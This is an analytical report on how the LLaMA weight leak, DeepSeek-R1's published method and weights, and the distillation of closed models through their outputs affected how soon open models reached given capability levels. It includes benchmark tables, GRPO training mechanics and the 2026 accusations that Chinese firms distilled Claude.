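If Meta had published its LLaMA paper but shared the weights with nobody, people could still have downloaded several older models. Touvron and colleagues give scores for some of them on MMLU, a test where random guessing would get 25%.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30 billion | 26.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 33.6% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 35.1% |
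| GPT-3 (weights never published) | 175 billion | 43.9% |
| GLM | 120 billion | 44.8% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 46.9% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 55.1% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 63.4% |

On MMLU, the smallest LLaMA was only slightly better than GPT-NeoX, though it was a third of the size. GLM, a Chinese model, matched GPT-3 but was too large for ordinary hardware. Flan-T5-XXL, which Google had released in 2022, beat even the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Google had trained it to follow instructions, which tends to raise MMLU scores, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Still, someone who only wanted a model to answer exam questions may have gained nothing from the leak unless they could run one of the larger LLaMAs.

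The leak probably gave people access to a small general-purpose base model up to about three months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. The weights became public on 3 March, and people could download Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, which were nearly as good, by 6 June at the latest, 95 days later.

This estimate assumes that a gap of 2.7 points on HELM doesn't matter much, and that MosaicML and the Technology Innovation Institute would have released their models on the same dates if LLaMA's weights had stayed private. The true figure is higher if competition from free LLaMA derivatives made them hurry, and lower if they spent extra weeks trying to catch up with LLaMA. The scores also come from Together, which was promoting a competing model.

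Three months is probably too short an estimate of the wait for a base model fully as good as LLaMA-7B, because RedPajama, Falcon and MPT were all still behind it in June. Meta released an improved version, Llama 2, in July, but if it had withheld LLaMA, it might have withheld Llama 2 as well. The wait would probably have been even longer for a model as good as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scored almost 30 points higher than GPT-NeoX on MMLU and took 12 times as many chip-hours to train as LLaMA-7B. Falcon also came in a 40-billion-parameter version, but Together's comparison did not include it.

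Other groups already had enough computing power to build an open model of this quality. Training BLOOM had taken 1.08 million chip-hours on the same type of chip, slightly more than the largest LLaMA, and OPT-175B had taken 0.81 million. Their developers had used that computing power to train very large models on relatively little text, in the style of GPT-3. A group with similar computing power could have followed the LLaMA paper in 2023 and produced a much better model, so the public probably would not have waited years for one.

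Some informed people had expected to wait years. The day after llama.cpp appeared, Willison wrote that he had thought it would be "a few more years" before he could run a model like GPT-3 on his own hardware. This is evidence of how sudden the change felt, but he had been guessing about other companies' plans, as Cottier had been with GPT-3.

The effect would be larger if the alternative was for Meta to publish nothing. RedPajama and OpenLLaMA would then have had no recipe to follow, although DeepMind's formula already favoured smaller models trained on more text. Pythia, which was clearly worse than LLaMA, shows roughly what EleutherAI could do without LLaMA's example. How much sooner the paper made better open models available depends on whether the developers of MPT and Falcon needed it. If they did not, its effect on the public's access was small.

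Companies that obeyed LLaMA's licence could not use it in products, so the leak did not give them a model they could use any sooner. The LLaMA paper may have done so, because it led to RedPajama and OpenLLaMA, which they could use. Willison saw the number of projects built on LLaMA despite its licence as a sign of strong demand for a fully open alternative.

### After Llama 2

Meta met much of that demand itself in July 2023 by releasing Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Until then, free weights had not obviously discouraged other developers. The original LLaMA's ban on commercial use had given Together a reason to build a competitor, but Llama 2 removed that reason for most companies.

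It is hard to tell how many projects this stopped, because developers who decided not to start one would have left no repository. In June, Together had been planning a second RedPajama on two to three trillion tokens, with a new training run and larger models. It later published the second dataset. OpenLLaMA's repository was last changed on 16 July 2023, just before Llama 2 appeared. The timing suggests a link but proves little, because Geng and Liu had already released the openly licensed copy of the first LLaMA that they had set out to train.

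LLaMA's design was easy for others to adopt. Touvron and colleagues had combined three published changes to the standard network, which they noted had been used in GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-Neo. RedPajama came fairly close to LLaMA with a different network, so the design was probably not a large advantage. Software was a better reason to copy it, because a developer who kept LLaMA's layout could use llama.cpp with little extra work, while Together's supporters had to make a modified version called RedPajama.cpp. The leaked weights thus helped people run models that Meta had no part in training.

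Two of LLaMA's 14 authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta in 2023 and helped found Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists only six of the original 14, and neither Lample nor Lacroix is among them. Mistral's early models drew partly on what its founders had learned at Meta, but they would have had this knowledge even if Meta had kept LLaMA secret. The release may still have helped them by letting investors see what they had built.

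By 2026 many developers, several of them Chinese, had released open base models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI have all published weights. In 2026 Willison was running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. With so many developers, one company's decision to withhold a model of ordinary quality would probably delay public access to comparable models by less than Meta's could have in 2023.

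## Reproducing a published training method: the open work after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Other groups began to reproduce the method, and by May *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) had compared about 20 such projects.

Most of these projects started from base models that Alibaba had already released, and many trained on text that R1 had generated, so the work can't all be credited to DeepSeek's paper.

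### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from the base model of DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, each containing reasoning and a final answer. The program compared the answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave the attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Attempts also earned a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right labels. DeepSeek didn't grade the reasoning or show the model examples of good reasoning.

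The training algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. If *G* attempts earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others.

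Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem whose answer is 12, and gives 12, 17, 8 and 144. Ignoring the reward for labels, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If two of the four had been correct, the advantages would have been 1 and −1. So a correct answer counts for more when the model usually gets the problem wrong. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

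The base model matters so much because the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce if the model almost never succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That is 93% when *p* is 15.6%, 15% when *p* is 1%, and less than 2% when *p* is 0.1%.

DeepSeek's base model started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, the school mathematics competition that OpenAI had used to present o1. After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero scored 77.9% (Zhang and colleagues quoted 71.0% in May). Its answers also grew much longer. Words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common, and "wait", which had been almost absent, became frequent after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek had not asked for these changes. Attempts in which the model went back over its work were presumably right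 more often, so the algorithm reinforced them.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand tidied examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 others on subjects such as writing. It then fine-tuned the base model on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The extra stages barely changed the AIME score, which rose to 79.8%, against 79.2% for o1. But they raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 24.7% to 87.6%. A group that only wanted the mathematical reasoning could copy R1-Zero's simpler procedure.

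### What DeepSeek published, and when

In January 2025 DeepSeek released inference code and the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models fine-tuned on R1's answers. It did not release its training code, its training data or many of the settings. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside study published in April, could describe R1-Zero's training data only as coming from "unknown sources". In May, Zhang and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had not released the configurations for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

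On 17 September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed, peer-reviewed version in Nature. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to the reviewers, including the kinds of data it had used. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, worked at Hugging Face, which was running its own reproduction.

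The expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles for reinforcement learning. It also gives the learning rates, the number of attempts per problem and the cost. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours and R1 another 41,000. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 more, for a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This figure is about an eighteenth of what DeepSeek had reported for pre-training the base model, but it excludes earlier experiments on smaller models.

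The expanded text still does not quite describe the full training method. At 32 problems a step, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used about 333,000 problems, counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different problems, but its list of reasoning problems contains only about 80,000. It may have trained R1-Zero on a larger set than the one it describes. DeepSeek also wrote that it was releasing its training data publicly, but left the placeholder "xxx" where the address should be.

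By September the best-known reproductions were several months old. Their developers had worked from the January paper, so the details published later cannot explain how quickly they worked.

### What the reproductions achieved

People use "reproducing R1" to mean several different things. The easiest is showing that R1-Zero's training method also improves a small model. Matching R1's scores is harder, and rebuilding R1 from scratch is harder still.

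The first attempts to reproduce the method used small models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a critique published in March 2025, already cited several. One was TinyZero, which applied reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Another was SimpleRL-Zero, which used 8,000 mathematics problems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics. The trained model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024.

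A longer answer is not necessarily better reasoned, and counting words like "wait" is a crude way to judge reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a related project, trained various open base models and used GPT-4o to look for particular habits in their answers, such as going back to correct an error, checking intermediate results, breaking a problem into smaller steps and working through all the possible cases.

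This kind of work took little compute. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, or 216 chip-hours. DeepSeek used about 470 times as many chip-hours, on newer chips, to train R1-Zero.

The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues collected for the best-known projects, with DeepSeek's own results from *DeepSeek-R1* for comparison.

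| Project | Starting model | Training material | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 36.7% | Not reported |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | R1's solutions to up to 220,000 problems | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | 48.1% | 36.0% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50.0% | Not reported |
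| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1's solutions to 1,000 problems | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek's own test on Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics, code and science problems | 47.0% | Not reported |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | See above | 79.8% | 75% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO are the closest reproductions of R1-Zero's method at a useful size. StepFun, a Chinese company, built Open-Reasoner-Zero with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers. ByteDance's DAPO team modified GRPO and left out problems on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from these. The team also rewrote its 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number, which made checking more reliable.

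The fairest comparison for both is DeepSeek's own test, because all three started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored one point more than DeepSeek, and DAPO scored three points more, a lead of about one problem out of the competition's 30. So by May at the latest, outsiders had used DeepSeek's method to match its results on a model of that size. ByteDance later improved the algorithm further and reached 60.4% with a version called VAPO.

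Open-R1 and s1 fine-tuned Qwen models on solutions that R1 had written, instead of repeating the reinforcement learning. Hugging Face built Open-R1's dataset by having R1 solve each problem two to four times and checking the answers. The s1 team filtered 59,000 questions down to 1,000 that were varied and difficult. The resulting model beat both Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, but it learned from R1's finished reasoning and started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

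None of these projects came near R1's 79.8%. Skywork-OR1, another model in the survey, scored 79.7%, but its developers had started from one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. That model already scored 72.6%, so Skywork-OR1 built on DeepSeek's work rather than reaching the same result independently. The models that did pass R1 without starting from its weights came from large companies. By May, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had scored 85.7% and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 had scored 86.7%, but neither company was trying to copy R1.

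No project in the survey rebuilt all of R1. The open reinforcement-learning projects used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. A full replication would have needed R1's unreleased training data and a base model like DeepSeek-V3, which costs millions of dollars to pre-train. Later in 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, including a reasoning version, with its data and code. Outsiders can study or repeat every stage of Olmo 3's training, which they still cannot do with R1. But Olmo 3 has its own design and data, so it is not a copy of R1.

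### The dependence on Qwen2.5

Of the 15 reinforcement-learning projects whose methods Zhang and colleagues compare, ten started directly from a Qwen2.5 model. Four started from models that DeepSeek, or someone building on its work, had made from Qwen2.5. The exception was MiMo, for which the electronics company Xiaomi trained its own base model. All the fine-tuned models in the survey also came from Qwen2.5.

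DeepSeek's early failures suggest that the choice of base model mattered. Its first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME. As the answers grew longer, they became repetitive. DeepSeek got good results only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and it advised other researchers to use large models.

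Yet SimpleRL-Zero and several other projects succeeded with 7-billion-parameter models. MiMo's 7-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning alone, slightly more than the 55.5% DeepSeek got by training a Qwen model of the same size on R1's answers. So size can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-Math specifically for mathematics, so it probably solved enough problems at the start to give the algorithm correct answers to reinforce.

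If Qwen could already do most of this mathematics, training it with R1's recipe may only have brought out existing ability, so the recipe may deserve less credit.

### Rewarding answers at random

Some researchers tested this by replacing the correct rewards with random ones, which contain no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Correct rewards raised the model's score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, almost three-quarters as much.

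The same trick did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some of them worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a math exam written after Alibaba released the model.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its own report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the training and test problems in the MATH dataset are so similar.

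Another explanation involves a detail of the algorithm. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the model. If ρ is the probability of a token after the update divided by its probability before, each token contributes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where "clip" stops ρ from counting beyond the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2. A token with a probability of 2% gains nothing more once it reaches 2.4%. A token with a probability of 90% would hit the limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so nothing holds it back. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing something like computer code, and on this account the training made it do so more often, which happened to improve its answers.

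The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Its supporters calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains on models unrelated to Qwen. The experiments used different prompts, limits and models, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that the instruction prompts the model to do something useful, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

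Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score from a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence that R1's method has been reproduced. The training data is another problem, because Light-R1, one of the projects in the survey, found that several open datasets, including Open-R1's, contained some MATH-500 problems. AIME 2025 is a better check because Qwen cannot have memorized it. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 36% on it, 12 points below its AIME 2024 score, while R1's score fell by only about five points between the two years.

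### Was R1 itself an illusion?

These findings cast much less doubt on R1 than on the small reproductions. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so a token with a probability of 2% could rise to 22% before reaching the clipping limit. With a limit that loose, clipping can hardly explain an improvement. DeepSeek also removed about six million texts from its mathematical pre-training data because they shared phrases with test problems, though it acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. R1 also solved 75% of AIME 2025, which DeepSeek had not seen when it trained the model.

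DeepSeek also faced suspicion that its base model had learned to reason from other companies' models. It acknowledged that some web pages in its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding any on purpose. To test whether the method needed such text, DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, while Alibaba's instruction-trained version scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

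This is the best evidence that the method does more than draw out memorized answers. The base model predates both o1 and the 2025 competition, and it scored almost four times as high on that competition as the ordinary version. The comparison is limited because DeepSeek ran the test itself and reported no result for random rewards.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticized the algorithm on different grounds. The usual form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. The model therefore has less reason to avoid long wrong answers than short ones. This could explain some of the growth in length that DeepSeek presented as the model learning to think for longer. The researchers removed the division by length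 and also the division by the standard deviation, which gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. Their corrected version took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024, a better result than SimpleRL-Zero had achieved with the same starting model.

DeepSeek's data partly answers the criticism. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens to solve easy competition problems from 2024 and more than 18,000 to solve the hardest. These figures count only correct answers, so a bias towards long wrong ones doesn't explain the difference.

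The critique also shows that GRPO was not essential. Other groups removed parts of it or replaced it, and their models still improved. The successful projects all had a capable base model, a large supply of problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

### How much R1 brought forward

The methods, data, software and base models for this work were all public before R1. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO in February 2024, and an older one, PPO, dated from 2017. The Allen Institute for AI had used rewards for checkable answers in Tülu 3 in November 2024. Researchers could take competition problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and check answers with Math-Verify, a free program. Qwen2.5 was available to download.

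Outsiders lacked good evidence that such a simple method was enough. OpenAI had not said how it rewarded o1, so its method might have been more elaborate. DeepSeek had tried two of the obvious more elaborate methods, scoring every step of the reasoning and using a search procedure like AlphaGo's, and reported that neither worked well enough to justify the trouble. Its report probably saved other groups some expensive experiments.

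Small details could also have misled people who tried the simple method on their own. DeepSeek found that PPO did much worse than GRPO with the default value of one setting in most open-source software, but almost as well once DeepSeek changed that value. A team that tried PPO with the default in 2024 might reasonably have concluded that the whole approach did not work.

Moonshot also published an account of its training method. It released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and wrote a paper on the model's training, which used a different algorithm on a 72-billion-parameter model. If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, researchers would still have had Moonshot's paper, but they would not have had the weights of a finished model to test it against, and might have taken it less seriously. Small reproductions like TinyZero and SimpleRL-Zero would probably have appeared by the middle of 2025,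 a few months later than they did. This is a guess, because nobody has estimated it properly.

R1's weights probably did more than the paper to speed up work on fine-tuning. All eight outside fine-tuning datasets in Zhang and colleagues' survey contain reasoning generated by R1. Researchers could not have collected the same material from o1, because OpenAI hid most of its reasoning. They could have used Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, whose weights had been available since November, but it was much weaker, scoring 50% on AIME 2024.

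DAPO reached the same score, 50%, some months later. People could already download a model of that standard before R1, so DAPO and the other open reinforcement-learning projects did more to show people how to train such a model than to give them a new capability.

For people who wanted a downloadable model as good as R1, the next candidate was Qwen3-235B, whose weights Alibaba released by early May 2025. If Alibaba would have released it on the same date anyway, DeepSeek's publication of R1's weights made that capability available about three and a half months earlier at most. The true figure could be higher, because R1 may have sped up Qwen3's release. Alibaba had three months to study R1's paper and weights, and an obvious commercial reason to compete with a Chinese rival that had suddenly become famous.

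## Copying a closed model through its outputs

Researchers could generate as much training text from R1 as they liked because DeepSeek had published the weights. Customers of a closed model can do something similar by collecting the answers they pay for, as Stanford's Alpaca team did with an OpenAI model. A developer can forbid this in its terms of service but can't take back answers it has already sent. Selling access is therefore also a release decision, and can change how soon other developers reach the same capability.

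### From answers to training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A company can distill a rival's model in four steps.

1. It writes prompts that cover the abilities it wants, often by having a model produce variations on a few examples.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
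3. It throws out the answers it can tell are wrong.
4. It fine-tunes its own model to make the stored answers more likely.

The teacher can also write problems for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

In its original technical sense, distillation gives the student more information than this. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token *v* a probability *p*(*v*), and the student gives it a probability *q*(*v*). Training adjusts the student to reduce

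$$-\sum_v p(v)\,\ln q(v)$$

A customer normally sees only the token *w* that the teacher chose, so training can reduce only −ln *q*(*w*). If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 40%, a student trained on those probabilities learns about both words from one example, while a student trained only on the text needs many similar examples to learn the balance between them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API because the probabilities are not available, and that people now use the word for training on text from a stronger model.

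Replication requires a good idea of the original's design and enough computing power to repeat its pre-training. Distillation requires neither, but the student must already be a capable model that someone has paid to pre-train.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Alpaca and Vicuna seemed to show that a cheap copy could nearly match OpenAI's models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this and found that the copies mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. The team included Geng and Liu, who had built OpenLLaMA.

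"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) tested copies of ChatGPT made by fine-tuning GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

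The copies did much worse on tests with definite answers. One was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| What the model learned from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples resembling the test questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both models worse at factual questions. Training on the 6,000 targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Copying one narrow skill was therefore much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

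The copies learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained copy also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues thought the crowd workers, who had no particular expertise, had missed mistakes in confident, well-organized answers.

Using a larger base model improved the scores far more than adding imitation data. The researchers concluded that a company with a much better base model had little to fear from imitators, but that a rival with an equally good one could easily copy its model's behaviour. They tried only simple ways of collecting data and did not use ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning.

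### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

By 2025, copiers had better base models, and some teacher models produced long written reasoning. DeepSeek made the six smaller models it released with R1 by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples produced with R1. It did no reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The scores in the table are percentages reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

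| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
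| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student scored less than half as high as R1 on that test, but three times as high as GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming, so its mathematics score is a poor guide to its general ability. The base model mattered as well as the size, since the largest Llama student scored lower on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size.

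Further reinforcement learning improved the students. Zhang and colleagues list one project that raised the smallest student's AIME score from 28.9% to 43.1% and another that raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 55.5% to 69.8%. A company can therefore start with distillation and then continue with its own training.

This was close to an ideal case for copying, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could see all of its reasoning, while o1's customers could not see all of o1's. Google first showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models, then hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

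### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using false accounts to train their models on the outputs of its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic believed it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
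| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image understanding, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China. It reported that the companies had gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would have produced reasoning examples even if Claude's original reasoning was hidden.

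Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish records that outsiders could check. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax valued the new model's answers, but that doesn't show how much they improved its own models.

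CNN asked all three companies for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply from any of them. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and DeepSeek had not responded publicly to that either. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately adding OpenAI's text to the pre-training data of the model behind R1, but that denial doesn't address the accusations about Claude.

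In April the White House took up the charge, alleging "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the accusation.

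### How much the copying helped

Even if every accusation is true, the copying may not have saved these companies much time. Anthropic, however, claimed that their advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used the claim to argue for restrictions it already supported on chip exports to China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats distillation as a way for Chinese developers to make up for a shortage of computing power.

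Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered three ways for poorer companies to keep up, and tried to estimate how far copying could help them.

Poorer companies could invent better methods, but richer companies also employ excellent researchers and can afford more experiments. Poorer companies could also copy their rivals' methods, but those rivals can copy theirs. Copying a method also takes time, because even a company that understood it immediately might need three months to train a model with it. Ho thought that only training on a stronger model's outputs clearly favoured the poorer company.

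He guessed that it could reduce the computing required severalfold, but probably not tenfold. With a threefold reduction, for example, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing would still be at a disadvantage of more than three to one.

Ho called the evidence for this patchy. The R1 students seemed to save several times the pre-training computing on science questions and far more on mathematics, which suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. In direct comparisons, voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. None of these cases measures the total computing that a company saves by copying a rival.

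Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, thinks distillation contributed less. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, 7 to 20 times the 20 billion used to fine-tune Olmo 3. He accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

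The number of exchanges alone does not establish that. If the exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Ho estimates that distilling R1 requires only about 4 billion. But the models distilled from R1 were learning to write long chains of reasoning for the first time. DeepSeek's models could already do this by 2026, so they would probably have learned much less from the same amount of data.

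Lambert's main argument concerns reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the work of training a leading model. The student has to learn from its own attempts, so a company can't replace them with answers bought from a rival. It could pay to have the rival's model grade them, as the technology writer Ben Thompson has suggested Chinese companies do. But in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand estimated that one large training run involves 20 to 40 million attempts, and Lambert argued that grading them all with the strongest American models would be slow and extremely expensive. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 of its exchanges for grading, they would have covered less than 1% of the attempts in such a run.

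Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model ranked third on a widely used index of model performance. Lambert argued in Interconnects that distillation could have contributed to it only "to a relatively small degree". He pointed to Moonshot's own technical work, including changes that the company said made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it had been for the previous generation. He also argued that if distillation were enough, anybody could catch up with K3 by training on its answers.

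That is a good argument against attributing all of K3's ability to Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude contributed little. Moonshot could have needed both its own methods and Claude's answers to finish by July. K3's high scores fit both explanations because they don't show how the model acquired its abilities. Brookings, another American think tank, takes a similar view to Lambert's and cites published Chinese research as evidence of real innovation. It doesn't estimate how much time distillation saved either.

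### What would settle the disagreement

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, has said he has seen no good analysis of how distillation affects the gap between leading models and their followers. Lambert and Brand describe a controlled experiment that could provide one. A developer would fine-tune one copy of a model on text from the latest Claude and another copy on the same amount of text from an older open model, keeping the rest of the training identical. Lambert and Brand doubt that anyone will publish such a comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it extracted Claude's reasoning.

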